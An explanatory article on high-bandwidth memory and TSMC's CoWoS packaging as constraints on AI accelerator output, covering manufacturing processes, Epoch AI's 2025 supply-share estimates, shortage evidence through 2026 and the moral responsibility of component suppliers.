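# High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging as bottlenecks in AI computing, and the responsibility of their suppliers

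## What high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging do

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of DRAM chips, the kind computers use as working memory, stacked vertically right beside a processor so that data reaches it many times faster than it would from elsewhere on the circuit board. Advanced packaging joins several chips so closely in one package that they work almost as a single chip. AI accelerators, which are processor packages built to train and run AI models, such as Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs, depend on both. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the HBM in the leading accelerators. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) does most of the packaging, using a process called CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate).

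Arguments about who is responsible for the risks of AI are mostly about the companies that train the models, Nvidia, and the cloud companies that rent out Nvidia's chips. The memory makers and TSMC come up far less often, although in recent years shortages of HBM, packaging or both have limited how many accelerators companies could build. Whether these suppliers carry a comparable responsibility depends in part on what each component does, whether an accelerator could work without it, and how hard it would be for another firm to make.

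### The parts of an accelerator

*AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) lists seven pieces of silicon in Nvidia's H100, for example. Each piece is called a die, and factories make many dies at once on a round wafer before cutting them apart. In the centre of the H100 is the 814-square-millimetre logic die, which does the arithmetic. Around it are six places for HBM stacks. In the common version, five hold 16 GB each, for a total of 80 GB, and the sixth holds a blank that only stiffens the package. All seven pieces rest on an interposer, a thin layer of fine wiring that connects them to one another. The interposer rests on a package substrate, a larger and coarser board that connects the whole assembly to the server.

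TSMC makes the logic die in one factory, a memory maker builds and tests the stacks in another country, and the two come together only at the packaging plant. Testing continues throughout production because an undetected fault wastes everything that later stages add. The customer also tests and approves a supplier's part before allowing it into a product, a process the industry calls qualification. Nvidia can therefore reject a memory stack even if it meets the published standard.

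### Why AI needs the bandwidth

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. What it learned in training is stored in a long list of numbers called parameters, or weights. To produce a token for one user, the processor reads the weights from memory, along with a growing record of the conversation so far (the key-value cache). It uses each weight only once per token, as *TileLens* (2026) points out, and has to read them all again for the next token. Memory speed therefore determines how fast the model produces tokens.

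A model of 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each has 70 GB of weights. The shortest possible time per token is 70 GB divided by the memory's bandwidth, the amount of data it can deliver each second. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) gives 51 GB a second for a module of DDR5, the current form of ordinary server memory, so ten modules supply about 0.5 terabytes (TB) a second. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) gives 3 TB a second for Nvidia's H100 and 8 TB a second for its later GB200. The last row of the table is for a hypothetical system with eight stacks of HBM4, the newest generation, at about 2 TB a second each.

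| Memory | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Time to read 70 GB | Most tokens per second, one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten DDR5 modules | 0.5 | 140 ms | 7 |
| Nvidia H100 | 3 | 23 ms | 43 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 8 | 9 ms | 114 |
| Eight HBM4 stacks | 16 | 4 ms | 229 |

These figures are upper limits because they leave out the cache and assume that the memory always runs at its rated speed. They also assume that the model uses all its weights for every token. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their weights for each token. This reduces the amount of data read from memory when serving a single user, but such models tend to be larger and so need more memory.

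Each token requires comparatively little arithmetic. Each weight is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so the total is about 140 billion operations. Over 9 milliseconds, that is around 16 trillion operations a second, a small fraction of what a modern accelerator can do, so most of the logic die would sit idle.

Operators get around this by serving many users together, which engineers call batching. If 32 people are waiting for their next token, the processor reads the weights once and applies them to all 32 conversations. At 8 TB a second, each person still waits 9 milliseconds, but the read time averages under 0.3 milliseconds per token. Batching would also help a machine with ordinary memory. With the ten DDR5 modules, 32 users could get about 230 tokens a second in total, each waiting 140 milliseconds for the next one. A large model can therefore run without HBM, and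 the case for using HBM is speed and cost. Batching is limited because each conversation has its own cache, which the processor must store and read separately, and long conversations use a lot of both capacity and bandwidth. According to Patel and colleagues, operators have handled the long outputs of reasoning models by putting fewer users in each batch, which has reduced their margins.

HBM helps most when a model is writing out an answer. When a model reads a prompt or is being trained, the processor handles many tokens at once, so arithmetic is more often the limit, as Ma and Patterson note. Training still depends on HBM, however. Every leading accelerator uses it for both training models and running them, and reinforcement learning, now a common form of training, has the model generate large amounts of text. On one measure that Ma and Patterson cite, the computing speed of Nvidia's GPUs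 rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

Chip designers have looked for alternatives to HBM. Cerebras and Groq tried to do without DRAM by filling very large chips with SRAM, the fast but bulky memory that processors use internally. Language models became too large for the SRAM, and both companies later had to add external DRAM. A newer proposal, high-bandwidth flash, would stack the kind of memory found in solid-state drives. Ma and Patterson estimate that one such stack could hold 512 GB, about ten times as much as an HBM4 stack, and read it out at a similar speed. But flash wears out with repeated writing and is slow to begin each read, so they expect it to supplement HBM rather than replace it.

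### How makers build a memory stack

HBM is fast because it transfers data over many lines at once. A DDR5 module exchanges data with the processor over 64 lines. An HBM stack used 1,024 until recently, and HBM4 uses 2,048. The HBM4 standard, published in April 2025 by JEDEC, the industry body for memory standards, specifies up to 8 gigabits a second per line, or about 2 TB a second across all 2,048 lines, the figure used above. Manufacturers can exceed the standard, and *Potential Applications of HBF in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) lists a twelve-layer Micron stack at more than 2.8 TB a second.

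To make a stack, a memory company etches narrow holes into DRAM wafers, then lines them and fills them with copper. These through-silicon vias will carry signals and power vertically between layers. *Tackling Key HBM and Advanced Packaging Bottlenecks for the AI Era* (An and Zhao, 2026), a page from the toolmaker Applied Materials, describes vias less than 3 micrometres across and more than ten times as deep. The company next adds tiny solder-tipped bumps, fixes the wafer to a temporary carrier and grinds away the back until the copper shows. According to An and Zhao, the dies end up about one twenty-fifth as thick as conventional DRAM, and silicon that thin warps easily.

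The makers then stack the dies. The bottom layer is the base die, whose circuits link the memory to the outside world. Up to HBM3E, the makers produced it with the same process as the memory above it. For HBM4, they have switched to the kind of process used for processors, as *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026) explains. Four, eight, twelve or sixteen DRAM dies go on top. *Machine-learning based methodologies for 3d x-ray measurement, characterization and optimization* (2021) describes an experimental stack in which the bumps connecting the dies were 20 micrometres wide and 40 apart. The researchers needed an X-ray microscope to look for misaligned or incomplete joints because these are hidden inside a finished stack. Samsung and Micron bond each layer in turn with heat and pressure. SK Hynix melts the joints in an oven and fills the gaps with resin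 in one go, which is quicker.

A fault in one layer can ruin all the others because power and signals for the upper dies travel through the lower ones, and the maker cannot simply remove a bad die from the middle. Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding* notes that a single unrecoverable defect is enough to ruin a stack, which is why manufacturers try to stack only dies that have already passed their tests.

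The risk of a failed bond also compounds with each added layer. A stack of eight memory dies on a base die has eight bonds. If each bond succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the chance that all eight hold is 0.99 to the eighth power, or 92 per cent. The chance falls to 89 per cent with twelve memory dies and 85 per cent with sixteen. (Patel and colleagues, whose method this is, give 87 per cent for twelve, apparently by mistake.) If each bond succeeded only 95 per cent of the time, about 54 per cent of twelve-layer stacks would survive. Stacking is harder in practice than this formula implies, because slight tilts that are harmless in one layer add up over twelve. Patel and colleagues think the greater losses come earlier, in making the dies, where the vias have to deliver enough power to the top of the stack.

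HBM needs more silicon than ordinary DRAM to store the same amount of data, partly because the vias take up room. Patel and colleagues calculate that one of SK Hynix's ordinary DRAM dies held 85 per cent more data per square millimetre than its HBM3. A memory maker can convert an ordinary DRAM line to HBM, but it first needs extra machines to etch, fill and expose the vias. It also gives up a good deal of ordinary memory for each wafer it converts.

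### How CoWoS joins memory to processor

An HBM3E stack needs more than a thousand data wires to the processor next to it, plus others for power and control. This wiring is too dense for a circuit board or an ordinary package substrate, but an interposer can hold it. CoWoS is a way of making interposers and mounting chips on them.

*AI Expansion* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) describes the process for CoWoS-S, the original version of CoWoS. TSMC etches vias partway into a blank silicon wafer and fills them with copper. It then builds several layers of fine wiring on the top face and finally adds copper pillars tipped with solder. The result looks like a chip but cannot compute because it has no transistors.

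In the next stage, called "chip on wafer", machines set tested logic dies and HBM stacks onto the interposer wafer, and an oven melts the solder to fix them in place. Resin fills the gaps underneath to protect the joints, and more resin encases the chips from above. TSMC then polishes the top, turns the wafer over and grinds the back of the interposer down to about 100 micrometres, roughly the thickness of a sheet of paper, to expose the buried ends of the vias.

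For the "on substrate" stage, TSMC puts larger solder bumps on that exposed back, cuts the wafer into separate packages and attaches each one to its substrate. The package is then ready for final testing. Mistakes are costly by this point because a bad joint under one memory stack can ruin a package that also contains a large logic die and several good stacks. TSMC's *HPC Wafer Level System Integration* calls CoWoS a "chip-last" process, meaning that TSMC makes the wiring first and adds the valuable chips afterwards.

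A later version, CoWoS-R, replaces the silicon interposer with copper wiring in a flexible polymer. Another, CoWoS-L, embeds small silicon bridges in a moulded interposer, so that the finest wiring goes only where it is needed. TSMC's *CoWoS®* recommends one or the other for the largest packages.

This work needs equipment from two kinds of factory. Making the interposer requires the etching and lithography tools of a chip factory, while the later steps require bonders, ovens, moulding presses and grinders, which a factory for logic dies does not need. Companies that specialise in packaging, such as ASE and Amkor, have the second set of machines but must buy silicon interposers from a chipmaker. Patel and colleagues think this is why chipmakers like TSMC usually keep the work in-house. TSMC does it in separate buildings, and the one it opened at Zhunan in June 2023 was larger than all its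 other packaging plants combined. Some tools can be shared with other kinds of packaging. In 2023, TSMC had spare machines for packaging smartphone chips that could do a few of the CoWoS steps. Because the work is done on whole wafers, the industry measures capacity in wafers per month.

Manufacturers can also connect HBM to a processor without CoWoS. Samsung has its own process, which Baidu has used. Intel embeds silicon bridges directly in the substrate. *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest version of Intel's method as the most credible alternative to CoWoS for large accelerators, though still behind it in several respects. JEDEC has been preparing a variant of HBM4 with fewer connections, which manufacturers could mount on a standard substrate without an interposer. If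 this variant succeeds, HBM will remain indispensable for longer than CoWoS.

### The question of responsibility

Many people dispute that frontier AI development, the building of the most capable models, imposes a risk on other people that needs justifying. If it does, are the firms that supply HBM and advanced packaging as responsible for that risk as the AI developers, Nvidia and the cloud companies are?

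A supplier can be responsible in the sense of being to blame for past conduct or in the sense of having a duty to act now. Blame depends on whether the firm acted wrongly in selling what it sold, given what it knew and could have done at the time. A duty to act now concerns the firm's next decision, which might be to question a customer, attach a condition to a sale or hold back supply. A firm can be responsible in one sense without the other. SK Hynix developed HBM with the chip designer AMD, which wanted it for gaming graphics cards, and first shipped it in 2015. It would be absurd to blame SK Hynix for today's language models because of that work, but the company might still have a duty now because of the position it now holds. Conversely, a firm could deserve blame for old sales but have no supply left to withhold because its customers went elsewhere long ago. Theories of complicity differ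 on how much a contribution has to matter before it brings blame.

Six features of a supplier's position might bear on either kind of responsibility.

An input is necessary if nobody can make an accelerator without it. As noted above, HBM is necessary only for competitive accelerators.

A necessary input is scarce, or binding, when it is in shorter supply than any other, so that a little more of it yields more accelerators. An input can be necessary for years without being binding, and the binding input changes over time. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published Patel's reports, named CoWoS as the binding input in 2023 and has since pointed to advanced logic and memory.

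A supplier's replaceability is how fully and how soon others could make up for its withdrawal. Common standards increase replaceability, because any maker's standard HBM can in principle work with any compliant processor. Custom base dies could reduce it by tying a stack more closely to one customer's design, and Ahmad and colleagues report that Nvidia plans to adopt them.

Specificity is the extent to which a product serves AI and little else. Ordinary DRAM has low specificity because it goes into phones and laptops as well as servers. By contrast, most HBM and most CoWoS capacity already went to AI by mid-2023, according to Patel and colleagues. Other uses included networking equipment and supercomputers.

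Knowledge is what a supplier knows, or ought to know, about the uses of its product and their dangers. It is easy to show that HBM suppliers know their product is used in AI. When JEDEC announced HBM4, an SK Hynix executive called HBM "one of the crucial components driving AI performance", and a Micron executive described it as the foundation of AI's growth. Samsung's statement did not mention AI, but the announcement listed generative AI first among the applications. Knowing that a product goes into AI systems does not mean knowing that those systems endanger anyone, and nobody quoted in the announcement discussed such dangers.

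Leverage is a supplier's ability to change what its customers do, and a dispute one step further up the supply chain illustrates it. Hanmi, a Korean company, had been the only supplier of the machines SK Hynix used to bond its memory stacks, until SK Hynix placed a large order with a competitor. According to Patel and colleagues, Hanmi withdrew its service engineers from SK Hynix's factories in April 2025. Without them, SK Hynix would soon have been unable to ship its most important products, and the competitor's machines had not yet arrived. SK Hynix gave Hanmi a small order, and the engineers returned. The dispute was about sales, not the dangers of AI. Hanmi's pressure worked because SK Hynix had no alternative supplier that month. Patel and colleagues doubted that Hanmi could do it again, since other toolmakers were already rushing to improve their machines.

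## Which input limited AI chip output in 2025

Of the six features, scarcity changes the fastest. It is also hard to measure, because TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity and the memory makers do not consistently report their HBM sales. In the fullest public estimate for 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of accelerators, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS capacity and over 90 per cent of its HBM by value. They used only about 12 per cent of advanced logic production, which supplies the wafers for the most modern processors. Epoch AI inferred that CoWoS and HBM were the main limits on how many accelerators companies could make, which is probably right, although the shares alone do not establish it.

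### How the scarcest input sets the output

An accelerator needs logic, packaging and HBM together, and more of one cannot make up for a lack of another. To find how many accelerators companies can build, divide the supply of each input by the amount that one accelerator needs, and take the smallest result:

output = min(logic supply ÷ logic per accelerator, packaging supply ÷ packaging per accelerator, HBM supply ÷ HBM per accelerator)

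Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is enough logic for 1,000,000 accelerators, enough packaging for 650,000 and enough HBM for 600,000.

| | Logic for | Packaging for | HBM for | Accelerators built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000,000 | 650,000 | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| 1% more logic | 1,010,000 | 650,000 | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| 1% more HBM | 1,000,000 | 650,000 | 606,000 | 606,000 |
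| 10% more HBM | 1,000,000 | 650,000 | 660,000 | 650,000 |

HBM is the binding input at the start. One per cent more HBM adds 6,000 accelerators, while one per cent more logic adds none. Ten per cent more HBM adds only 50,000, because packaging then becomes the binding input and some of the new memory goes unused. If TSMC lost 5 per cent of its starting packaging capacity, output would not change. If it lost 10 per cent, it could package only 585,000 accelerators, and output would fall by 15,000.

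A new accelerator design can change the result as much as a new factory can. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists 192 GB of HBM for Nvidia's B200 and 288 GB for the later B300. If every accelerator in the example needed 50 per cent more memory, the same HBM supply would be enough for only 400,000 of them.

The formula simplifies by treating each supply as fixed. In practice, a chip designer can sometimes get more wafers by outbidding a phone maker, and a memory company can convert a line from ordinary DRAM to HBM. "Supply" here therefore means the amount accelerator designers could obtain in the period at a price they were willing to pay.

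### How Epoch AI estimated the shares

Each share is the amount of an input the four companies used, divided by world supply. Epoch AI had to estimate both numbers.

Epoch AI first estimated how many chips were sold. Companies report revenue for whole divisions, so it assumed which products made up the sales and divided the revenue by estimated prices. It then added chips that Nvidia and AMD had finished or begun but not yet sold, since these had already used wafers and memory. The two companies report this inventory in dollars, so Epoch AI divided by its estimate of what each chip's parts cost. It made no such adjustment for Google and Amazon, whose chips go mainly into their own data centres, and thinks it therefore slightly undercounted the inputs they used.

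In 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20 accelerators after new US export restrictions, which allowed a check on the conversion from dollars to chips. Epoch AI's cost estimates imply that the write-off covered 600,000 to 700,000 chips, the same range that others had reported independently.

Epoch AI then calculated how much of each input the chips had used. For an accelerator with one logic die, a wafer with room for 60 dies provides about 40 accelerators if 70 per cent of the dies work and 95 per cent of those survive packaging. The packaging calculation depends in the same way on how many interposers fit on a wafer. Epoch AI measured HBM use in dollars, multiplying each chip's memory by an estimated price per gigabyte.

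A chip that ships in January contains parts from the previous autumn. Epoch AI assumed that logic dies were made about 16 weeks before shipment and that packaging, which uses up the HBM, took place about 8 weeks before. It therefore compared the logic in 2025's chips with production from about September 2024 to August 2025, and the HBM with supply from about November 2024 to November 2025. The shift matters because the HBM market was growing quickly. Micron put it at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. Moving the window back eight weeks reduces the later figure to about $31.6 billion, so the same purchases make up a share of the market about a tenth larger.

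To estimate the supply of advanced logic wafers, Epoch AI divided TSMC's reported revenue from the 3- to 5-nanometre generations, the most advanced that accelerators then used, by estimated wafer prices. It scaled up the result because TSMC has about 90 per cent of such production, and arrived at 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. For CoWoS, it took analysts' figures for year-end capacity and assumed steady growth in between, which gave 580,000 to 625,000 wafers.

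Nearly all these quantities are uncertain, so Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo simulation. It gave each quantity a low, a likely and a high value, picked a random value within each range, and calculated the shares. It repeated this 10,000 times, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. The published figure is the middle result, and the published range contains 90 per cent of the results. Because the simulation picks each value independently, errors in different quantities tend to cancel out. If several estimates came from the same mistaken source and erred in the same direction, the real uncertainty would be wider than the published range.

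Most of the limitations Epoch AI lists concern information that companies don't disclose. Sales are hardest to divide among products when a company is changing from one generation to the next. Epoch AI also estimates die yields, packaging yields, and the share of Nvidia's and AMD's inventories made up of accelerators. For unfinished chips, it simply assumes that half were still bare logic dies and the other half already had their memory and packaging.

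A later version of the model, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, gives about 90 per cent for HBM, 87 per cent for CoWoS and 10 per cent for logic. It counts the components that companies used in 2025, whereas the first version counted the chips they shipped. It also shortens the lag for logic to 10 weeks, measured from when a wafer is finished. Outside estimates are generally close. The market-research firm TrendForce puts the four companies' combined share of HBM at 95 per cent. JP Morgan's figure for Google's CoWoS wafers is higher than Epoch AI's, at 96,000 against 81,000, perhaps because it includes other customers of Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPUs. Some of this agreement is weak confirmation, because Epoch AI takes its CoWoS capacity figures from TrendForce and other analysts and then compares its results with theirs.

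The later version also follows the shares by quarter, and there the two inputs move in opposite directions:

| Share used by the four companies | CoWoS | HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| First quarter of 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Last quarter of 2025 | 84% | 97% |

Epoch AI's view in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) is that the bottleneck shifted from packaging in late 2024 and early 2025 to memory afterwards. It has more confidence in its annual figures than in its quarterly ones. For the first quarter of 2025, the estimated use and supply of TSMC's CoWoS packaging were so close that use exceeded supply in many runs of the simulation.

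### What a high share proves

Accelerator designers buy over 90 per cent of HBM, which is evidence that it has few other uses, but their share would be much the same in a shortage or a glut. Suppose demand in the invented example fell to 400,000 accelerators. The memory makers could still produce HBM for 600,000, so they would cut prices and leave machines idle. Accelerator designers would still buy nearly all the HBM sold, because hardly anyone else uses it, just as airlines buy most of the world's jet fuel in good years and bad.

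Epoch AI's HBM total is the value of the market, so it excludes unsold memory, whereas its CoWoS total is capacity, which includes any idle machines. A share of 99 per cent at the start of 2025 is therefore some evidence that TSMC's packaging lines were full. The share later fell, as one would expect if the shortage eased, but the remaining 16 per cent at the end of the year is not all spare capacity, because it includes packaging for companies that Epoch AI does not track, such as Meta and Microsoft. Averages also hide differences between versions of CoWoS. Industry reports described stocks building up for CoWoS-S in mid-2025 while CoWoS-L, which Nvidia needed for its Blackwell generation, remained in short supply.

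The jump in the HBM share is also misleading because part of it came from a drop in Chinese purchases. Chinese companies, which also wanted HBM for AI, stockpiled it before US export controls took effect at the end of December 2024. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to China that month. Chinese purchases then fell sharply, which raised the remaining buyers' share but, taken by itself, made HBM easier for American companies to get.

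The shares show how far the four companies could have expanded by taking supply from other buyers. They already had 90 per cent of the HBM, so taking all the rest would have increased their supply by only 11 per cent. They had only 12 per cent of advanced logic and could in principle have increased that supply more than eightfold. To get more HBM or CoWoS, they had to wait for suppliers to build more capacity, but they could get more logic by outbidding phone and PC makers. Epoch AI calls logic "a softer constraint" for this reason.

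TSMC's advanced lines were heavily used even though AI accelerators took a small share of their output, so making more accelerators would have meant fewer chips for other customers. Epoch AI thinks that Apple alone probably took more 3-nanometre wafers than all four accelerator designers together.

Market concentration is also easy to confuse with scarcity. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared the inputs to AI on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. Advanced packaging scored 8,100 and HBM 4,174, while the use of frontier models scored only about 1,150. Akimitsu treats a high score for such an input as the sign of a genuine bottleneck. That is reasonable if the worry is losing the input altogether, which is the paper's main concern. But a firm with 90 per cent of the market contributes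 8,100 to the index whether it has more orders than it can fill or half its machines are idle, so the index is better evidence of how hard a supplier is to replace than of whether its product is scarce.

### Signs of a shortage in 2025

Showing that an input was scarce requires evidence that buyers wanted more than they could get, such as unfilled orders, longer delivery times, rising prices or buyers' offers to fund suppliers' expansion.

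The evidence that packaging limited output is strongest for the beginning of 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain*, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, said in early 2025 that advanced packaging capacity had quadrupled in under two years and was still a bottleneck. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said CoWoS was sold out through 2025 and into 2026. Sellers have some reason to exaggerate demand, but Nvidia gained little by telling investors that it could not get enough packaging.

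SK Hynix and Micron had sold all their HBM for 2025 by the second half of the year. This is only moderately strong evidence of a shortage, because a company that sells on annual contracts can sell out in an ordinary year by planning well. Customers' later offers to SK Hynix are stronger evidence. By May 2026, according to Epoch AI, some had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines and even for the lithography machines to go in them.

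The four companies' spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Memory's share of component costs rose from roughly half at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025. These increases do not by themselves show that HBM limited chip output, because a B300 has 3.6 times as much HBM as an H100, so spending on HBM would have risen even if the price per gigabyte had not.

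The evidence supports Epoch AI's account fairly well for the start of 2025, when packaging limited output, and for the end, when memory did. The limiting input in the months between is less certain. Futurum Group expected packaging and memory to remain critical bottlenecks in the second half of the year, and the shortage of CoWoS-L suggests that both may have been for Nvidia.

### What limits production in late 2026

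In 2025, most of Nvidia's and Amazon's accelerators used TSMC's 5-nanometre family of processes. During 2026, all the main accelerator families began moving to the 3-nanometre process, N3, which phone and PC makers were already using. By March, SemiAnalysis considered N3 wafers one of the biggest constraints on AI computing, if not the biggest. It expected AI to take just under 60 per cent of N3 output in 2026 and 86 per cent in 2027. These figures cover only N3 and include server CPUs and networking chips, so they are not comparable with the earlier 10 or 12 per cent. They suggest that AI companies are running out of other buyers to outbid. Taking every remaining wafer would increase AI's supply by two-thirds if its share were 60 per cent, but by only about a sixth if its share were 86 per cent.

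SemiAnalysis estimated that a quarter of the N3 wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 would be enough for about 700,000 more of Nvidia's new Rubin accelerators, if Nvidia could also find the memory and packaging. TSMC cannot quickly add N3 lines because it has run out of cleanroom space, and SemiAnalysis expected it to fall short of demand for two years. On 15 October, TSMC announced another 3-nanometre factory in Tainan because of customer demand (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). The factory is due to start volume production in the first half of 2028.

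SemiAnalysis ranked memory as the next constraint. Memory companies used to have a reason to convert production lines to HBM, because it earned them more than ordinary DRAM. By early 2026, ordinary DRAM had become so expensive that its margins were close to those on HBM or higher. HBM also takes roughly three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM. If sales of consumer devices fell by a quarter, this would free ordinary DRAM equal in bits to nearly 80 per cent of the year's HBM demand, but the same wafers would make only enough HBM to meet about a quarter of that demand. SemiAnalysis expected a smaller fall, of 10 to 15 per cent.

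Others put memory first. In May, Epoch AI expected the memory bottleneck to last through 2027 and advanced logic to become a more serious limit over the next few years. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (2026), adapted from a consultancy's report, argues that qualification has become the binding constraint. In the formula, a customer's HBM supply includes only the stacks it has qualified, however many more a factory could produce. The same note reports that Nvidia approved HBM4 from all three makers in June, which weakens the argument.

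Packaging seems to have become less of a problem, though accounts differ on how much less. TechSoda cites a TrendForce projection that the gap between CoWoS supply and demand would shrink from about 20 per cent early in 2026 to about 10 per cent by year-end. In July, Chen's *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (2026) still described both CoWoS and advanced wafers as tight. According to an October report that TSMC had not confirmed, the company was considering raising CoWoS prices by up to 20 per cent. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* adds that the wait for some chipmaking tools had grown to as much as eight months, from three to six, and that customers wanting more wafers than TSMC had allotted them might pay up to 25 per cent extra. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*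 (2026) reports that TSMC's finance chief promised enough CoWoS capacity to meet demand.

These accounts are easier to reconcile if, as SemiAnalysis believes, TSMC plans its packaging capacity around the number of wafers it expects to have, since extra packaging lines would have no logic dies to package. Wafers and packaging would then run short at about the same time. More of either alone would add few accelerators, but a cut in either could still reduce output.

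The limiting input can also differ between buyers, because each has its own contracts. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the three months to late October 2026, mainly because of multiyear memory agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Nvidia said that demand still exceeded supply, and it expected higher component and manufacturing costs to reduce its gross margin from 74.8 per cent to between 71 and 72 per cent in the next quarter. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that her company needed more advanced wafers and that memory was tight across the industry, according to an investor newsletter, Money Morning's *The Chip Shortage Just Got a 2027 Date Stamp* (2026). In December, EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026)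 reported that Broadcom was short of optical components and circuit boards as well as wafers. Most likely, leading-edge wafers and HBM both limit output in late 2026, for different companies or at different times, and packaging is close to doing so.

The slowest-growing input need not be the scarcest. Some people think electricity is now the limit, and a Stanford course page calls energy capacity the binding input because it is growing by 15 per cent a year, compared with 45 per cent for chip production. But suppose there were enough electricity for 2,000,000 accelerators, growing by 15 per cent a year, and enough HBM for 600,000, growing by 50 per cent. Electricity would not become the scarcer of the two until the fifth year.

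A shortage of electricity immediately limits how many AI chips can run, but it reduces the number produced only when buyers stop ordering chips they cannot plug in. Okaz's *الرقائق.. تصطدم بجدار الكهرباء*, which reports on an analysis by Morgan Stanley, notes that a company can own thousands of processors and be unable to run them because its grid connection is late. In March, SemiAnalysis treated power as one of the constraints that came before the silicon shortage. Nvidia still had more demand than it could meet in November, so a lack of electricity had not yet ended the chip shortage.

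## TSMC's packaging capacity, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023, TSMC expected its revenue to fall by about 10 per cent that year. Customers in nearly every market were cutting their chip stocks, with AI the one clear exception. In TSMC's *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), C.C. Wei told analysts that the company could make all the processor dies its AI customers wanted, but that it would struggle to fill every order because CoWoS capacity was so tight. He expected the shortage to ease towards the end of 2024.

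CoWoS was still a specialised service, and TSMC had little warning that it would need much more capacity. AI server processors brought in only about 6 per cent of its revenue. The company forecast that this business would grow by almost 50 per cent a year for five years, but its chairman at the time, Mark Liu, warned against extrapolating from a "short-term frenzy". He said TSMC could not predict whether the sudden demand would last into 2024. The company was also holding its capital spending to the lower end of the planned range, but it promised to double CoWoS capacity in 2024. The shortage began because demand exceeded forecasts, and nothing in the company's statements suggests that it wanted to hold AI back.

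The relief Wei expected did not arrive. According to VectorShift's summary of the October 2025 earnings call, TSMC's managers still described capacity for AI as very tight in both chipmaking and packaging. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said packaging was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth". He was answering a question about a rival process from Intel, so he had a reason to present any orders Intel won as overflow. But the admission was awkward for a supplier, and he said much the same later in the call. In October 2026, as 张 reports, he said that even large yearly expansions could not fully meet demand. Packaging probably held back at least some customers in 2026, alongside the shortages of wafers and memory.

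### Estimates of capacity

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity. Wei refused to give an exact number in 2023, and managers declined again when an analyst asked about their plans for 2026. The available figures, including those behind Epoch AI's total for 2025, are analysts' estimates.

| Date | Estimated CoWoS capacity (wafers per month) |
|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
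| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 | over 106,000, or 130,000 at year-end |
| 2027 | 227,000 (reported target) |
| End of 2028 | 260,000 (forecast) |

If these figures are roughly right, TSMC exceeded its promise to double packaging capacity in 2024, and by 2026 it had six to ten times as much as at the end of 2023.

The estimate of 106,000 and the target of 227,000 come from Tom's Hardware, which cites industry figures relayed by TrendForce. The 130,000 and 260,000 come from analysts quoted in *台積電 CoWoS 產能擴產仍無法跟上 AI 需求 訂單外溢非台積電陣營*, an article on the Taiwanese news site UDN. The estimates for 2026 may describe the same expansion at different points, since Tom's Hardware gives no month for its figure. If capacity rose steadily from 70,000 at the end of 2025 to 130,000 a year later, it would average 100,000 over the year and pass 106,000 in August.

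The later figures are harder to reconcile. Under the reported target, TSMC would more than double its capacity in 2027 alone, whereas the analysts cited in UDN expect doubling to take two years. Both could be right only if TSMC built very quickly in 2027 and then slowed sharply.

Demand has continued to exceed supply despite this expansion. The research firm Counterpoint estimated in September 2026 that CoWoS supply would fall about 20 per cent short of demand in 2026 and 10 per cent short in 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC Taps GlobalFoundries In $2B AI Chip Deal*. TrendForce projected a faster improvement.

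### What slows expansion

Growth in wafer capacity overstates growth in finished accelerators, because the packages are getting larger. Chipmakers measure interposers in reticles. One reticle is 858 square millimetres, the largest area a lithography machine can print in a single step. *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that TSMC was mass-producing 5.5-reticle packages with room for 12 HBM stacks, and planned much larger ones. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, which sets an upper limit on how many interposers fit.

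| Year | Largest interposer (reticles) | Area (mm²) | Wafer area ÷ interposer area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5.5 | 4,719 | 15.0 |
| 2027 | 9.5 | 8,151 | 8.7 |
| 2028 | 14 | 12,012 | 5.9 |

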